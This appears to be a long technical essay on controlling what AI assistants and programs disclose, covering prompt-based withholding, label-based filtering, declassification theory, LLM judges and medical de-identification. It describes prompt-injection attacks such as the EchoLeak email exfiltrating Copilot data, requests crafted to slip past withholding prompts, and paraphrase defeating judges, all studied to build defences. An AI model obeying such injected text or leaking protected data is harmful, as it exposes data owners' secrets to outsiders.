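|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 131 leaked | 0 of 120 leaked | 2 of 11 leaked |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 of 131 leaked | 3 of 120 leaked | 8 of 11 leaked |

The wrapper didn't make the agents less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99% of the tasks with it and 83% without, partly because the unprotected model sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack. Eleven malicious requests are too few to measure the leak rate precisely, but the difference between the two models is large enough to matter to a buyer. An API key is also easy to recognise, and models may well do worse with secrets like the firm's, where the single word "coast" reveals most of the answer.

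Elaborate instructions can fail badly when someone is trying to get round them. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested a prompt that made the model follow a fixed procedure of checking who was asking, seeking the data owner's consent and waiting for a reply. Other researchers had developed the prompt by repeatedly attacking and repairing earlier versions. With it, the model leaked 1.9–3.0% of the sensitive items under the attacks they had found, but 43.8–75.6% under three new attacks that Shim and colleagues devised using only ordinary requests. The procedure was sound, but the model had to recognise when to start it, and the new requests didn't look like requests for information.

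Their alternative, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It still uses a language model to compare the proposed output with the protected records, but that model works outside the conversation and the agent cannot skip it. Leakage across their tests fell to between 0 and 3.3%. The agent completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the prompt-based defences. So a model's judgment was much more reliable, though still imperfect, when the person seeking the secret couldn't talk to it.

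### Prompt injection

A model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as a single sequence of text. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in a document, web page or email that the model then treats as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system, only a way to put text where the model will read it.

SQL injection is a similar weakness in databases, which programmers can now prevent by sending commands and data separately. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against expecting the same fix for prompt injection. Its post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its privileges. Developers can train a model to favour its real instructions or mark which text is data, but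 the underlying technology "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The agency thought that prompt injection might never be fully fixed. According to The Record, it advised organisations to treat prompt injection as a lasting risk and manage it through design and operation, which might mean limiting what they use the models for.

The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail and files, shows how this defeats ordinary permissions. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could extract company data by sending one crafted email, without the employee clicking on anything. The email got past Microsoft's filter for such attacks. Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out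 of 10, though Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild.

Copilot was built to respect the employee's permissions, but the data would have gone to the sender of the email. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, attributes such attacks to the combination of private data, exposure to hostile text and a channel to the outside. A system that checks labels against the actual recipient closes that channel to restricted data even if hostile text has manipulated the model. In the AgentDojo tests, attackers succeeded 152 times against the basic agent, 21 times against Fides with its policy checks off, and never against Fides with the checks on.

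Models are getting better at resisting injection. Shim and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as a production model from four months earlier. That makes an accident less likely, but an attacker who can send unlimited emails needs only one to work.

### The case for letting the model judge

The best argument for instructed withholding is that permissions are a poor record of what people should be told. Every guarantee above assumes correct labels, but there is little reason to expect correct labels when officials habitually overclassify. A list of permitted readers also captures little of the context that matters. Shim and colleagues themselves say that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who is asking, why, and their relationship to the data's owner.

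Filtering can also make an answer false. With the memo removed, the contractor's assistant still has the Low delivery timetable, which shows nothing unusual in May, so it may well tell him that deliveries will run normally. A model that had read the memo could avoid this error and compare the delay with his routes to judge whether he should be warned. It might also detect when two permitted documents together identify Harwick, which a filter that checks each document separately will miss.

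Besides, a human reviewer reads the whole file before releasing any of it, and nobody suggests blindfolding her.

These are good reasons to use a model's judgment somewhere in the process, but the model doesn't have to exercise it while talking to the person who wants the secret. The human reviewer finishes before the reader sees anything, she usually has a colleague or superior to consult, and the reader can't make her repeat the review by asking slightly different questions.

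### Matching the method to the task

When an assistant serves many people with different clearances, the firm should filter the sources before the model generates an answer, and accept that some answers will be unhelpful. The assistant should tell every reader, in every answer, that its sources may be incomplete, so that the warning doesn't reveal whether anything was withheld. When an agent works for one cleared person, filtering by that person's permissions still lets it read what it needs, but the firm must also check the labels on everything the agent sends to anyone else. A person can decide the exceptions if there are few enough to read carefully.

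Telling the model what to withhold suits cases where the reader is allowed to see the source and the aim is tact or relevance. For example, a summary of the memo for the board might leave out Ruth Haddon's name. If the model includes it by mistake, this does little harm because the board is allowed to read the memo.

For the contractors' question, the firm would do best to separate writing the notice from answering questions about it. A model could draft the notice from the memo in a session that no contractor can reach, and the draft would stay High until someone authorized to release it approved the wording. The firm could then store that one sentence as a Low document, which the contractors' assistant would find by ordinary search.

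## Formal rules for what a program may release

A person can approve one notice by reading it, but a program that releases information every day needs a rule that covers all its outputs in advance. Suppose the firm wants to publish the average salary of its staff while keeping each person's pay secret. Noninterference forbids this outright, because changing anyone's pay changes the average. Some programming languages that track secrets therefore have a command, usually called declassify, that marks a deliberate release:

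```
average := declassify((h1 + h2 + ... + hn) / n)
```

Here h1 to hn are the salaries, and anyone may read the variable "average".

A declassify command guarantees little by itself. *A Model for Delimited Information Release* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2004) gives the example of a program that declassifies the average salary, but first copies one employee's salary over everyone else's. The average then equals that employee's salary, and the program publishes it. A reviewer who read only the line with the declassify command would find nothing wrong. Researchers call this misuse of a permitted release to get a different secret out "laundering".

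### What, who, where and when

In a survey of the field, Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sorted release rules along four dimensions:

- *What* the program may release. A shop's log might record the last four digits of a card number and nothing else.
- *Who* controls the release. A label can name the owner of the data and let only that owner declassify it.
- *Where* in the system the release happens. Rushby's Downgrader policy is an example, and so is a rule that secrets may leave only at marked lines of code.
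- *When* it happens. A vendor might release a software key only after the buyer has paid. Hicks, Swamy and Tsang (2007), in *Toward Specifying and Validating Cross-Domain Policies*, give the example of a label that keeps a document Secret until 2010 and Unclassified from then on.

Most formal definitions cover one dimension and leave the others open, which is how many of the attacks below get through.

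### Secrets the observer may not tell apart

A "what" rule can be stated without mentioning the program's code. The rule groups together secrets that match on everything the observer is allowed to learn. The program is secure if any two secrets in the same group give the observer the same output.

For example, suppose a program may reveal whether a secret integer is even or odd. The integers then fall into two groups, and the rule for any two integers m and n (with the same public inputs) is:

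if m mod 2 = n mod 2, then output(m) = output(n).

A program that prints "even" for both 4 and 10 passes. One that prints the last digit fails, because it prints 4 for the first and 0 for the second. A program that prints nothing also passes, since the rule limits what a program may release but doesn't require it to release anything.

Noninterference is the special case in which all secrets belong to one group. At the other extreme, every secret has its own group and the program may print anything. The firm's rule for contractors divides memos into those that imply a disruption next quarter and those that do not. The program must print the same notice for every memo in the first group, whichever site it names.

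### Delimited release

Sabelfeld and Myers turned this idea into a rule for programs with declassify commands. They called the expressions inside those commands "escape hatches", and together these form the list of what the program may reveal. With two levels, High and Low, a program satisfies delimited release if the following holds for every pair of starting memories M₁ and M₂:

if M₁ and M₂ agree on all Low variables, and e(M₁) = e(M₂) for every listed expression e, then the two runs end with the same Low values.

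The condition applies only when both runs finish. *VERONICA* (2020), a later paper on concurrent programs, explains that the condition assumes the attacker might already know the values of the listed expressions and requires that he learn nothing else from the program.

For example, suppose the firm has two employees. In one memory, the first earns 2,000 and the second earns 3,000. In the other, their salaries are swapped. The average is 2,500 in both, so an observer must see the same result. A program that averages the original salaries prints 2,500 each time. The laundering program fails this requirement because it first copies one salary over the other, so it prints 2,000 in one case and 3,000 in the other.

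Because the rule evaluates the listed expressions in the *starting* memory, it rejects programs that repeat a permitted comparison with new values to reveal more of a secret. Sabelfeld and Myers describe an electronic wallet that reveals whether a customer's secret balance covers the price of an item and, if so, deducts the price. A malicious version puts this purchase in a loop and sets the prices itself. Suppose the balance is 13 and the prices are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Only the third purchase fails, so the program has found the balance, 8 + 4 + 1. The rule allows the program to reveal only whether the starting balance covers the price in memory at the start. The program violates the rule because it distinguishes between customers whose balances both cover that price.

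Nobody can test every pair of memories, so Sabelfeld and Myers also devised a check that a compiler can run. It enforces the usual ban on copying High data into Low variables, and it rejects any program that changes a variable and later uses it in a declassify command. They proved that every program that passes the check satisfies delimited release. The check also rejects some harmless programs, such as one that replaces a secret number with its parity and then declassifies the result. In *A graded modal approach to relaxed semantic declassification*, Rajani, Coleman and Kanabar describe a function that doubles a secret number and returns the parity of the result. The answer is always 0, but most checkers reject the function because its output appears to depend on the secret. Their system can accept such functions based on what they compute.

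### How a permitted release can reveal too much

An invertible function is one whose input can be worked out from its output. Two secrets agree on the value of such a function only if they are the same secret. Listing f(h), where f is invertible, therefore creates the same groups as listing h, and the program may print h itself. Sabelfeld and Sands give this example, which satisfies delimited release:

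```
l := declassify(f(h)); l := h
```

This is a serious problem if f is an encryption function. A programmer might reasonably list the encrypted form of a secret as safe to publish, and under the definition, the program could then publish the secret too. The same is true of a hash, a scrambled form in which systems store passwords, if no other password has the same hash. The definition takes no account of how hard it is to undo the function, so whoever writes the list must consider what an observer with unlimited computing power could work out from each entry. If the firm listed the closing site's reference number, for example, the program would also be allowed to release the site's name.

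Delimited release also treats every listed expression as released, so it cannot express a rule that a program may reveal either of two secrets but not both. Such a rule would be useful for an encrypted message and its one-time key, because each is harmless alone but together they reveal the message.

A rule that limits only the amount released leaves another gap. Suppose a shop may log at most four digits of a card number at each purchase. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that this rule doesn't specify who picks the digits. An attacker who can choose different ones each time can collect a 16-digit number in four purchases. Always releasing the *last* four digits closes this gap, because a second purchase reveals the same digits as the first. If the digits can't be fixed in advance, the system also needs a rule about who chooses them.

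### Attackers who influence the release

Robust declassification is a rule of this kind. It requires that an attacker who can influence the program learn no more than one who only watches it run. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers first defined it for abstract systems, and Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, adapted it to programs such as this one:

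```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Here x and y are public and z is secret. An attacker who can set x controls whether the release happens, and one who can get another secret copied into z controls what is released. The release is robust only if an attacker can do neither. To check this, the compiler gives each variable an integrity label, as Fides does for messages and tool results. Both the data and the decision to release it must have high integrity.

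Write c[a] for the program c with an attacker's code a inserted. Robustness requires, for all starting memories M₁ and M₂ and all attacks a and a′, that

if c[a] looks the same from M₁ and M₂, then c[a′] also looks the same from M₁ and M₂.

The condition requires that an attacker who cannot distinguish two secrets with one attack cannot distinguish them with any other. Checking it means comparing four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacks.

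This definition does not limit what the program releases. A program that prints every salary is robust if no attacker can affect it. Robustness also rules out some ordinary programs. A password checker has to reveal whether a guess was right, and the guess may come from an attacker. Myers and colleagues therefore added an endorse command, which lets a program treat untrusted data as trusted, and defined a weaker guarantee, called qualified robustness, for programs that use it.

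*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) uses a sealed-bid auction to show that endorsement can be abused. Alice and Bob send bids to an auctioneer, whose program endorses both and later reveals them. The bids' label prevents either bidder from reading them. But data may flow between variables with the same label, so Bob can submit "Alice's bid plus one" without ever seeing her number. He wins at the lowest possible price, and the older checkers accept the program.

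The remedy, transparent endorsement, lets a program endorse a value only if the person who supplied it could have read it. Bob could not have read a bid computed from Alice's, so the auctioneer may not endorse it. The repair involves loosening the labels so that each bid has its own bidder's label, which lets the compiler detect and stop the flow of Alice's data into Bob's. Nonmalleable information flow combines robust declassification with transparent endorsement.

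Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, replaced these definitions with simpler ones in November 2026. For every real attacker, there must be a weaker attacker who could have brought about the same results and learned the same things. The properties differ only in what the weaker attacker may do:

| Property | May read public data during the run | May change untrusted data |
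|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | No | No |
| Robust declassification | Yes | No |
| Transparent endorsement | No | Only to values he supplies himself |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Yes | Only to values he supplies himself |

In the auction, Bob cannot reliably bid one more than Alice if he must supply his own number, so the program fails the last test.

The new definitions depend only on a program's behaviour. If the auctioneer's program always returned 0, whatever the bids, nobody could gain anything from it, but the 2017 definition would still reject it because it contains endorse commands. The 2017 definition also needed a complicated exception for "inept" attackers, who learn less than they could have. Without the exception, comparing an inept attack with a good one would make a safe program look unsafe. Kanniwadi and Myers checked all their proofs with the proof assistant Rocq.

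### Four principles for a release rule

With so many definitions in circulation, Sabelfeld and Sands proposed four principles as sanity checks.

*Semantic consistency* requires that the verdict on a program stay the same when code that contains no declassify command is replaced with equivalent code. This rules out definitions that depend on how the program is written. For example, a policy might release a secret h only through a function f that returns its input unchanged. A definition that accepts a program that prints f(h) but rejects one that prints h treats two identical behaviours differently.

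*Conservativity* requires a security definition to classify a program with no declassify commands as secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference. The definition therefore cannot allow unmarked leaks or reject harmless programs. One "when" definition violates this by rejecting a program that changes a public variable only if h > h, which is never true.

*Monotonicity of release* means that adding a declassify command to a secure program cannot make it insecure. A "where" definition by Heiko Mantel and Sands violates this principle because it assumes that an observer can see when each declassification happens. If a program declassifies something harmless only when a secret equals 42, the definition counts the declassification event itself as a leak.

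The last principle, *non-occlusion*, requires that a declassify command never hide another leak. The need for it is clearest from a naive rule that accepts any two runs as long as one of them executes a declassify command. That rule satisfies the other three principles, yet a program could declassify something trivial and then print all its secrets. Delimited release has a subtler version of the fault:

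```
if true then l := h*h else l := declassify(h*h)
```

The second branch never runs, but it adds h*h to the list, which permits the unmarked leak in the first branch. In *Localized Delimited Release*, Askarov and Sabelfeld combined "what" with "where" to prevent laundering like this. A simpler precaution would be to keep the list outside the program. Sabelfeld and Myers mentioned this option but did not pursue it. Dead code could not then add to the list, and the person approving releases could read it without reading the program, much as a reviewer uses a classification guide.

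Sabelfeld and Sands treated a policy's failure to satisfy one of the four principles as a sign of possible weakness that needs an explanation, but they did not think every policy must satisfy all four.

### Programs that use chance

The definitions so far compare individual outputs, which doesn't work for a program that makes random choices, as language models usually do. Such a program can print different things on two runs with the same secret, so a test for equal outputs would reject it even if it leaked nothing. Comparing the sets of *possible* outputs is too lenient. That test would accept a program that prints a secret bit correctly nine times out of ten, because the program can print 0 or 1 whatever the bit is, even though an observer learns a good deal from the output.

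The comparison has to be between probabilities. For any two secrets s and t that agree on everything releasable, and for every output o,

P(o | s) = P(o | t).

Sabelfeld and Sands extended the equivalence approach to probabilistic programs in *A Per Model of Secure Information Flow in Sequential Programs* (2001). A looser version, approximate noninterference, accepts a program if an attacker's chance of telling secrets apart stays below a chosen constant.

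Kanniwadi and Myers consider only deterministic attackers, and argue that this loses no generality because a randomised attacker is a mixture of deterministic ones. Their argument applies to deterministic programs, so probabilities must still be compared when the program is random.

*Language-Based Security for Low-Level MPC* (Skalka and Near, 2024) gives probabilistic rules for protocols in which several people compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. In one example, three participants add up secret numbers, such as salaries. Each splits his number into random-looking pieces, sends some of them to the others, and publishes the sum of the pieces he then holds. The three published sums add up to the total. A participant who knows the total and his own salary can already rule out some possibilities for the other two salaries. The rule requires that the messages he receives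 not change the probabilities of the remaining possibilities.

Their probabilistic version of robust declassification does not guarantee this, because it treats whatever the protocol declassifies as the policy. A separate proof must show that the protocol reveals nothing beyond the total. For protocols that work on single bits, a computer can produce that proof by running every combination of secrets and random choices. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so this works only for small protocols. Skalka and Near verify larger ones by proving properties of small parts and combining them.

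## Whether a model's summary can meet a formal release rule

Delimited release gives the firm an exact version of its rule for contractors. The list of releasable expressions has one entry: whether deliveries will be disrupted next quarter. Let D(m) be the answer, yes or no, for a memo m. For a language model, the rule takes its probabilistic form: for any two memos m and m′ and any text s,

if D(m) = D(m′), then P(s | m) = P(s | m′),

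where P(s | m) is the chance that the contractors receive the text s when the memo is m.

### A model that has read the memo

Suppose another memo closes Aldbury, an inland site that handles only dry goods, and delays deliveries there by three days in May. D is yes for both this memo and the Harwick one, so the contractors must receive any given text equally often in the two cases. If a model summarises either memo as "Deliveries will be disrupted next quarter" 98 times in 100, but adds "to the coast" the other two times when the memo is about Harwick, it breaks the rule, because it would hardly ever add those words for Aldbury.

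A model can also break the rule without writing anything that looks like a leak. Suppose it tends to write "Deliveries will be disrupted next quarter" for coastal sites and "Next quarter, deliveries will be disrupted" for inland ones. A contractor who notices this can tell from the word order which kind of site is more likely. A reviewer who sees only one notice would approve either sentence.

Nothing about how language models work suggests that the probabilities will be equal. As Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GIF*, any word of a model's input may weakly affect any later word. An instruction to mention only disruption should weaken the influence of the site's name, but there is no reason to think it removes that influence entirely. If the firm made the model always choose its most likely next word, many pairs of memos would probably give identical notices. But the rule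 covers every possible pair, and the firm can test only a few. Even for a single memo, testing is a poor way to find rare leaks. If a model mentions the coast in an average of one summary per 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 trials will show no mention of it.

Now suppose the model receives only the word "yes" or "no" instead of the memo. Its output then depends on the memo only through D(m), so two memos with the same answer give the same output probabilities. This is true of any model, however badly trained, as long as nothing else the contractors can observe, such as when the notice appears, depends on the rest of the memo. The model may invent a detail and write "Deliveries to the coast will be disrupted". That would be a bad notice, but it would comply with the rule because the model would have been just as likely to write it if the memo had been about Aldbury. Since the notice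 only has to convey a yes or no, the firm might as well use two fixed sentences instead of a model.

### Who answers yes or no

All this assumes that someone supplies D(m). In the wallet example, the program found the value of the listed expression by comparing two numbers. The memo has no field for disruption, so someone has to decide whether a three-day delay counts. The simplest solution is for the memo's author to tick a box, which needs no model. That won't work for an archive or for thousands of incoming reports, so the firm may want a model to read each of those documents and decide.

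The model's answer, g(m), may differ from D(m). For example, the model might count a three-day delay as disruption for chilled goods but not for dry ones. It would answer yes for Harwick and no for Aldbury, and the contractors would see different notices for two memos that should look the same to them. The firm could list g(m) as the releasable expression in place of D(m), and a program that passed on only the model's answer would satisfy the new rule exactly. But the model's answers would then determine what "disrupted" means.

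Someone may also manipulate the answer. A contractor's email in the file might contain an instruction to answer yes only if the closing site is on the coast. If the model follows this prompt injection, the contractor chooses what the firm releases, which robust declassification forbids.

Still, one yes-or-no answer can, on average, at most double an outsider's chance of guessing the site, from one in 16 to one in eight. But if the model answers yes only for Harwick, a yes identifies the site. And four answers to well-chosen questions are always enough to identify one site out of 16. The firm should therefore ask the model the question once per memo, store the answer and give everyone the same one.

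Ordinary code has to enforce the limit by accepting exactly "yes" or "no" from the model and discarding anything else, including explanations. If the contractors can see that the model failed to answer, they can receive three possible answers instead of two.

### Listing the summary itself

The firm might try to avoid these difficulties by putting "the model's summary of the memo" on the list of releasable expressions. Let S(m) be that summary, with the model's random choices fixed in advance. The rule becomes

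if S(m) = S(m′), then output(m) = output(m′).

A program that outputs S(m) satisfies the rule by definition, whether the model writes "Deliveries will be disrupted next quarter" or copies out the whole memo. If the model copies the memo, S is an invertible function, so the rule permits the program to release anything in it.

Such a rule still prevents the program from sending out more than the summary, and a compiler's check could ensure that nobody alters the memo before the model reads it. But the model alone determines what the summary contains. An official could easily grant this permission by mistake, reading "a summary" as "a summary without the sensitive parts".

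### Proofs about the program around the model

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved a security property for programs that call a language model, without assuming anything about what the model writes. Programs in LLMbda, their small programming language for agents, can prompt a model, open a separate conversation, and run code the model has written. Every value and every conversation has a label, and the model's reply takes the label of the conversation that produced it.

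For two runs that differ only in their secrets, let μ and ν give the probability of each outcome a Low observer might see. By the main theorem, there is a third set of probabilities that sums to at most one and is at least as large as both μ and ν for every outcome. If both runs always finish, μ and ν each sum to one, so both must equal the third set and therefore each other. If the runs sometimes fail to finish, the distance between μ and ν is at most the average of the two failure rates.

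The firm needs this equality, but LLMbda achieves it for all pairs of memos, including those that disagree on D. This is noninterference, so the contractors get no notice. Zhang's Agent libOS is similarly strict about text that one process passes to another. The labels stay on the text, so an agent cannot declassify the memo by having a helper summarise it.

LLMbda has an endorse command, which marks untrusted data as trusted. It cannot lower confidentiality, so if a program endorses a secret password, the password stays secret. By a second theorem, secrets stay protected even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs and the program endorses them. Garby and colleagues note that swapping the two halves of the label would turn endorse into a declassify command. The theorem would then protect integrity but would not limit how much of the memo came out.

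They also describe a restricted version of endorse that accepts only values from a list fixed in advance and leaves the old label on anything else. With n values on the list, one use should let through at most log₂ n bits, though they leave the proof to future work. The same restriction on a declassify command would give the firm its yes-or-no answer.

The proofs matter because label tracking is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL retries blocked plans in a loop that its label tracking doesn't cover. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and an attacker can repeat the process to recover the whole secret.

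### Releases from a list

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, by Santos-Grueiro (2026), puts trusted code between the model and each release. The system is designed to stop an outsider's text from gaining control over an agent's actions, which is the opposite danger to leaking secrets, but the method also applies to secrets. A model may propose a value taken from an untrusted document. Trusted code then converts the value to a standard form, checks it against a policy, and issues a "typed release" that is valid for only one destination. For example, a file path taken from an error log may fill the field for a file path, but it cannot select a tool or count as an approval. Suitable types include time intervals and short lists of options, but never broad explanations in natural language.

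For the memo, the type would be a yes or no about disruption, and the value could go only into the contractors' notice. The trusted code could check that the value has the right form, but not whether it is true or whether the model chose it to signal something else.

In Santos-Grueiro's tests on 192 attack cases, a system that checked only the format of the model's output allowed the unauthorised action every time, while the full system never did. In 400 programming tasks, the full system allowed no unauthorised action and the agent completed 231 of the tasks safely. These results depend on people writing good policies. An audit of the policies for 24 kinds of action initially found 18 faults, including releases with no stated destination.

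*MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents Minimum-Necessary Communication, a protocol for choosing which of several possible messages one agent sends to another. The application generates the candidates, which might include a full explanation, a redacted summary and a bare statement that the task is done. A validator removes those that break the rules or would be useless to the recipient, and the protocol sends the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated risk. It attaches a contract that specifies the message's purpose, recipient and expiry time, where it may go next and whether anyone may store it. One version also adds each message's estimated risk to a running total and refuses messages that would push the total over a risk budget.

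The bit limit holds only if the firm fixes the wording of the candidates before anyone reads the memo. Otherwise, the application may write them after seeing the private data, and the "redacted summary" could contain anything, even if the list of candidates is short.

Xu and colleagues ran the protocol 600 times on tasks in which agents must cooperate while keeping some facts private. When the agents shared freely, the best of five attackers guessed the secrets 32.6 percentage points more accurately from their internal messages than from the public result alone. The protocol cut this advantage to 3.5 points. Sending only bare receipts did just as well, so most of the gain probably came from restricting the form of the message. The contracts helped by limiting how released text could be reused. In a test where every method released the same text, forbidden reuse succeeded 99.9% of the time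 if the method only rewrote messages and 0.4% of the time under the protocol. But contracts bind only software inside the firm's system, so a contractor who has read the notice can still repeat it to anyone.

### A second model as judge

Another approach is to let one model write freely and have a second model, the judge, decide whether the text may be released. In FlowSeal, by Shim and colleagues, the judge answers either SAFE or BLOCKED. They prove that no text derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised reader unless the judge wrongly answers SAFE. The proof is short because it does not address the harder problem of showing that the judge's answers are correct.

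The judge clearly matters in Shim and colleagues' tests. Under one attack, the complete system leaked 0.5% of the sensitive items, compared with 24.9% when they replaced the judge with a rule that approved everything. With a rule that blocked everything, the agent completed no tasks. The judge's main weakness was paraphrase, and they expect that an attacker could also split a fact across several messages that each look harmless.

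A FlowSeal judge that followed its instructions perfectly would block the firm's notice, because it must block any message that reveals, paraphrases or summarises a protected record, and "Deliveries will be disrupted next quarter" summarises the memo. The data's owner can authorise releases, but only of whole records. The firm would have to instruct the judge to check something else, such as whether the text reveals anything beyond the fact of disruption, and Shim and colleagues did not test that.

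Even then, a judge that reads one notice cannot check delimited release, which depends on what the writer would have produced from other memos. The judge would approve both versions of the sentence whose word order reveals the coast. The firm could prevent this by having the judge approve only one exact wording for each answer, but it would then be using a fixed list again.

Štorek and colleagues try to give the judge better evidence. Their method, GIF, makes tiny changes to the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and calculates how far the probabilities of the next word move. A passage that moves them a lot has a strong influence on the output. If U is a random change of size τ to the passage and Y is the next word, they prove that

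information(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(1 + τM) + o(τ).

The left side measures how much the next word reveals about the change. The matrix M describes how strongly a change in each direction moves the probabilities, 1 is the identity matrix, and o(τ) is an error that becomes negligible compared with τ as the changes shrink.

The proof covers only one prompt, one next word and very small changes. Replacing "Harwick" with "Aldbury" is not a small change, so the bound doesn't limit what a contractor can learn by comparing possible memos. The scores are still useful for deciding what to check. For example, only the memo's last sentence mentions deliveries, so a notice that drew heavily on the name of the site would be worth checking. With GIF's help, a small judge matched or beat GPT-5.5 at finding violations, for less than an eightieth of the cost.

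| Design | Proved | Only tested | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda | Secrets do not affect Low outputs, apart from whether a run finishes (checked by computer) | Resistance to planted instructions; usefulness | Labels on data sources; checks where data leaves |
| Context-to-Execution Integrity | No theorem; a guarantee conditional on the trusted parts | Blocking of unauthorised actions | Policies, validators, tracking of influence, host software |
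| Minimum-Necessary Communication | No theorem | Leakage, reuse and usefulness | Contracts, candidates, validator, risk estimates, monitor |
| FlowSeal | No unauthorised release unless the judge errs | The judge's reliability | The judge, record labels, code that intercepts messages |
| GIF | The score does not undercount the effect of very small changes (checked by computer) | Value of the scores for finding real leaks | Labels and the final judge |

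### The case for free text

A fixed list is safe because it leaves out information, but readers need some of that information. A contractor told only that deliveries will be disrupted doesn't know whether to expect a delay of three days or three weeks. The firm could add options for the length of the delay and the month, but every addition reveals more about the memo, and a list of 16 options is long enough to identify the site. The list's author must also foresee what readers will need. A list written for late deliveries has no entry for a flood or a strike. A fixed list could hardly give a defendant an adequate substitute for classified evidence.

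Some tasks require values that can't be listed in advance. The banking agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda sometimes has to take an account number or an amount from an untrusted file, and their bit limit does not apply to such values. When they removed the agent's ability to endorse untrusted data, one model completed 30 of 48 tasks, down from 36.

Xu and colleagues measured the trade-off between completing tasks and exposing forbidden information on 400 cases, many of which had no safe short answer. A method that rewrote messages freely completed 74.5% of the tasks and exposed forbidden information in 19.4% of cases. The basic version of their protocol completed 68.4% and exposed it in 4.2%. Another version could hand the private part of a task to a trusted broker, which did the work and returned only a permitted result. This version completed 80.4% of the tasks and exposed forbidden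 information in 1.6% of cases, but it used the broker in 41.6% of them.

A broker could help the firm's contractors too. Each would submit his routes and learn whether his own deliveries would be late, so the carrier of dry goods would not hire drivers he doesn't need. But a contractor could submit invented routes to test one site after another, and two honest contractors who compared answers might work out that the delay affects chilled goods on the coast. In this example, the detail that makes the notice more useful also identifies Harwick.

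But much of what a reader wants from a summary isn't secret. Once the firm has released the yes-or-no answer, a model that has never seen the memo can combine it with the Low timetable and a contractor's questions to advise him on spare drivers and alternative dates. The advice reveals nothing about the memo beyond that answer, no matter how long or specific it is. If he needs to know that the delay is three days, someone with the authority to release that fact must decide whether to do so.

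## Removing identifiers automatically and measuring what is missed

Researchers who study doctors' notes need the text itself, so a hospital that shares the notes can't reduce them to a yes or no. But most of what the hospital has to hide is names, dates and numbers, so its release rule can list the kinds of item to remove. Software has applied such lists to medical records for decades, and researchers have measured how much the software misses.

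In the United States, the list comes from the privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It has 18 types of identifier, including names, places smaller than a state, dates other than years, telephone numbers, medical record numbers and ages over 89. The 18th covers any other unique number, code or characteristic. Instead of following the list, a hospital may have an expert determine that the risk of anyone identifying a patient is "very small".

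### How software finds identifiers

The oldest method uses word lists and patterns. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008) describes a program called deid that looks up words in lists of names, hospitals and towns, and uses patterns to find identifiers with a regular shape, such as telephone numbers. It also has lists of clues, such as "Dr." before a name, and of words that are usually harmless. When such a program makes a mistake, its users can see why and correct the list. But many names are also common English words or medical terms. Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, counted 16,095 such names in American official records.

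A trained sequence tagger relies more on context. People first mark the identifiers in hundreds of records, and the program learns from these to label each word as part of an identifier or not. *De-identification of Patient Notes with Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Dernoncourt, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of "Parkinson", which a program should remove after "Mr." but keep in "Parkinson's disease". Their neural network learned its own clues from words and letters, whereas programmers had to choose the clues for earlier taggers.

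A tagger also learns the writing habits of whoever wrote its training records. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, cites a tagger that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes from another source, while word-list programs found 97%.

A language model needs only instructions and perhaps some examples to find identifiers. One method is to ask it to return the whole note with a placeholder in place of each identifier, but the model may cut the note short or change other words. Burkin instead asks the model to list the identifiers. Ordinary code then removes each one from the note and ignores anything on the list that the note doesn't contain. Burkin's program releases nothing if any part of it fails.

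### Recall and precision

Two fractions describe how well a program did:

- recall = identifiers removed ÷ all identifiers in the text
- precision = identifiers removed ÷ everything removed

Low recall leaks secrets and low precision destroys useful text. A program that deletes everything has perfect recall.

Both depend on what counts as one item. Suppose a program has to remove the names, places and dates from the firm's memo, which are "Harwick", "30 April", "Ruth Haddon" and "May". These are four identifiers, made up of six words. If the program misses only "Haddon", its recall per word is five out of six, or 83%. Per identifier, it is three out of four, or 75%, if a half-removed name counts as a miss. Burkin counts an identifier as found when the program removes any part of it, which would make recall 100%. Per document, recall is zero, because the only document still contains a surname.

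### Results before language models

Human reviewers also miss many identifiers. Neamatullah and colleagues had 14 clinicians look for identifiers in about 130 notes, and the clinicians' recall ranged from 63% to 94%, according to Dernoncourt and colleagues. Neamatullah and colleagues put recall at 81% for one person and 94% for two people together. Their program had an estimated recall of 94.3% on nursing notes they had not used to develop it, which they thought was probably still too low for public release.

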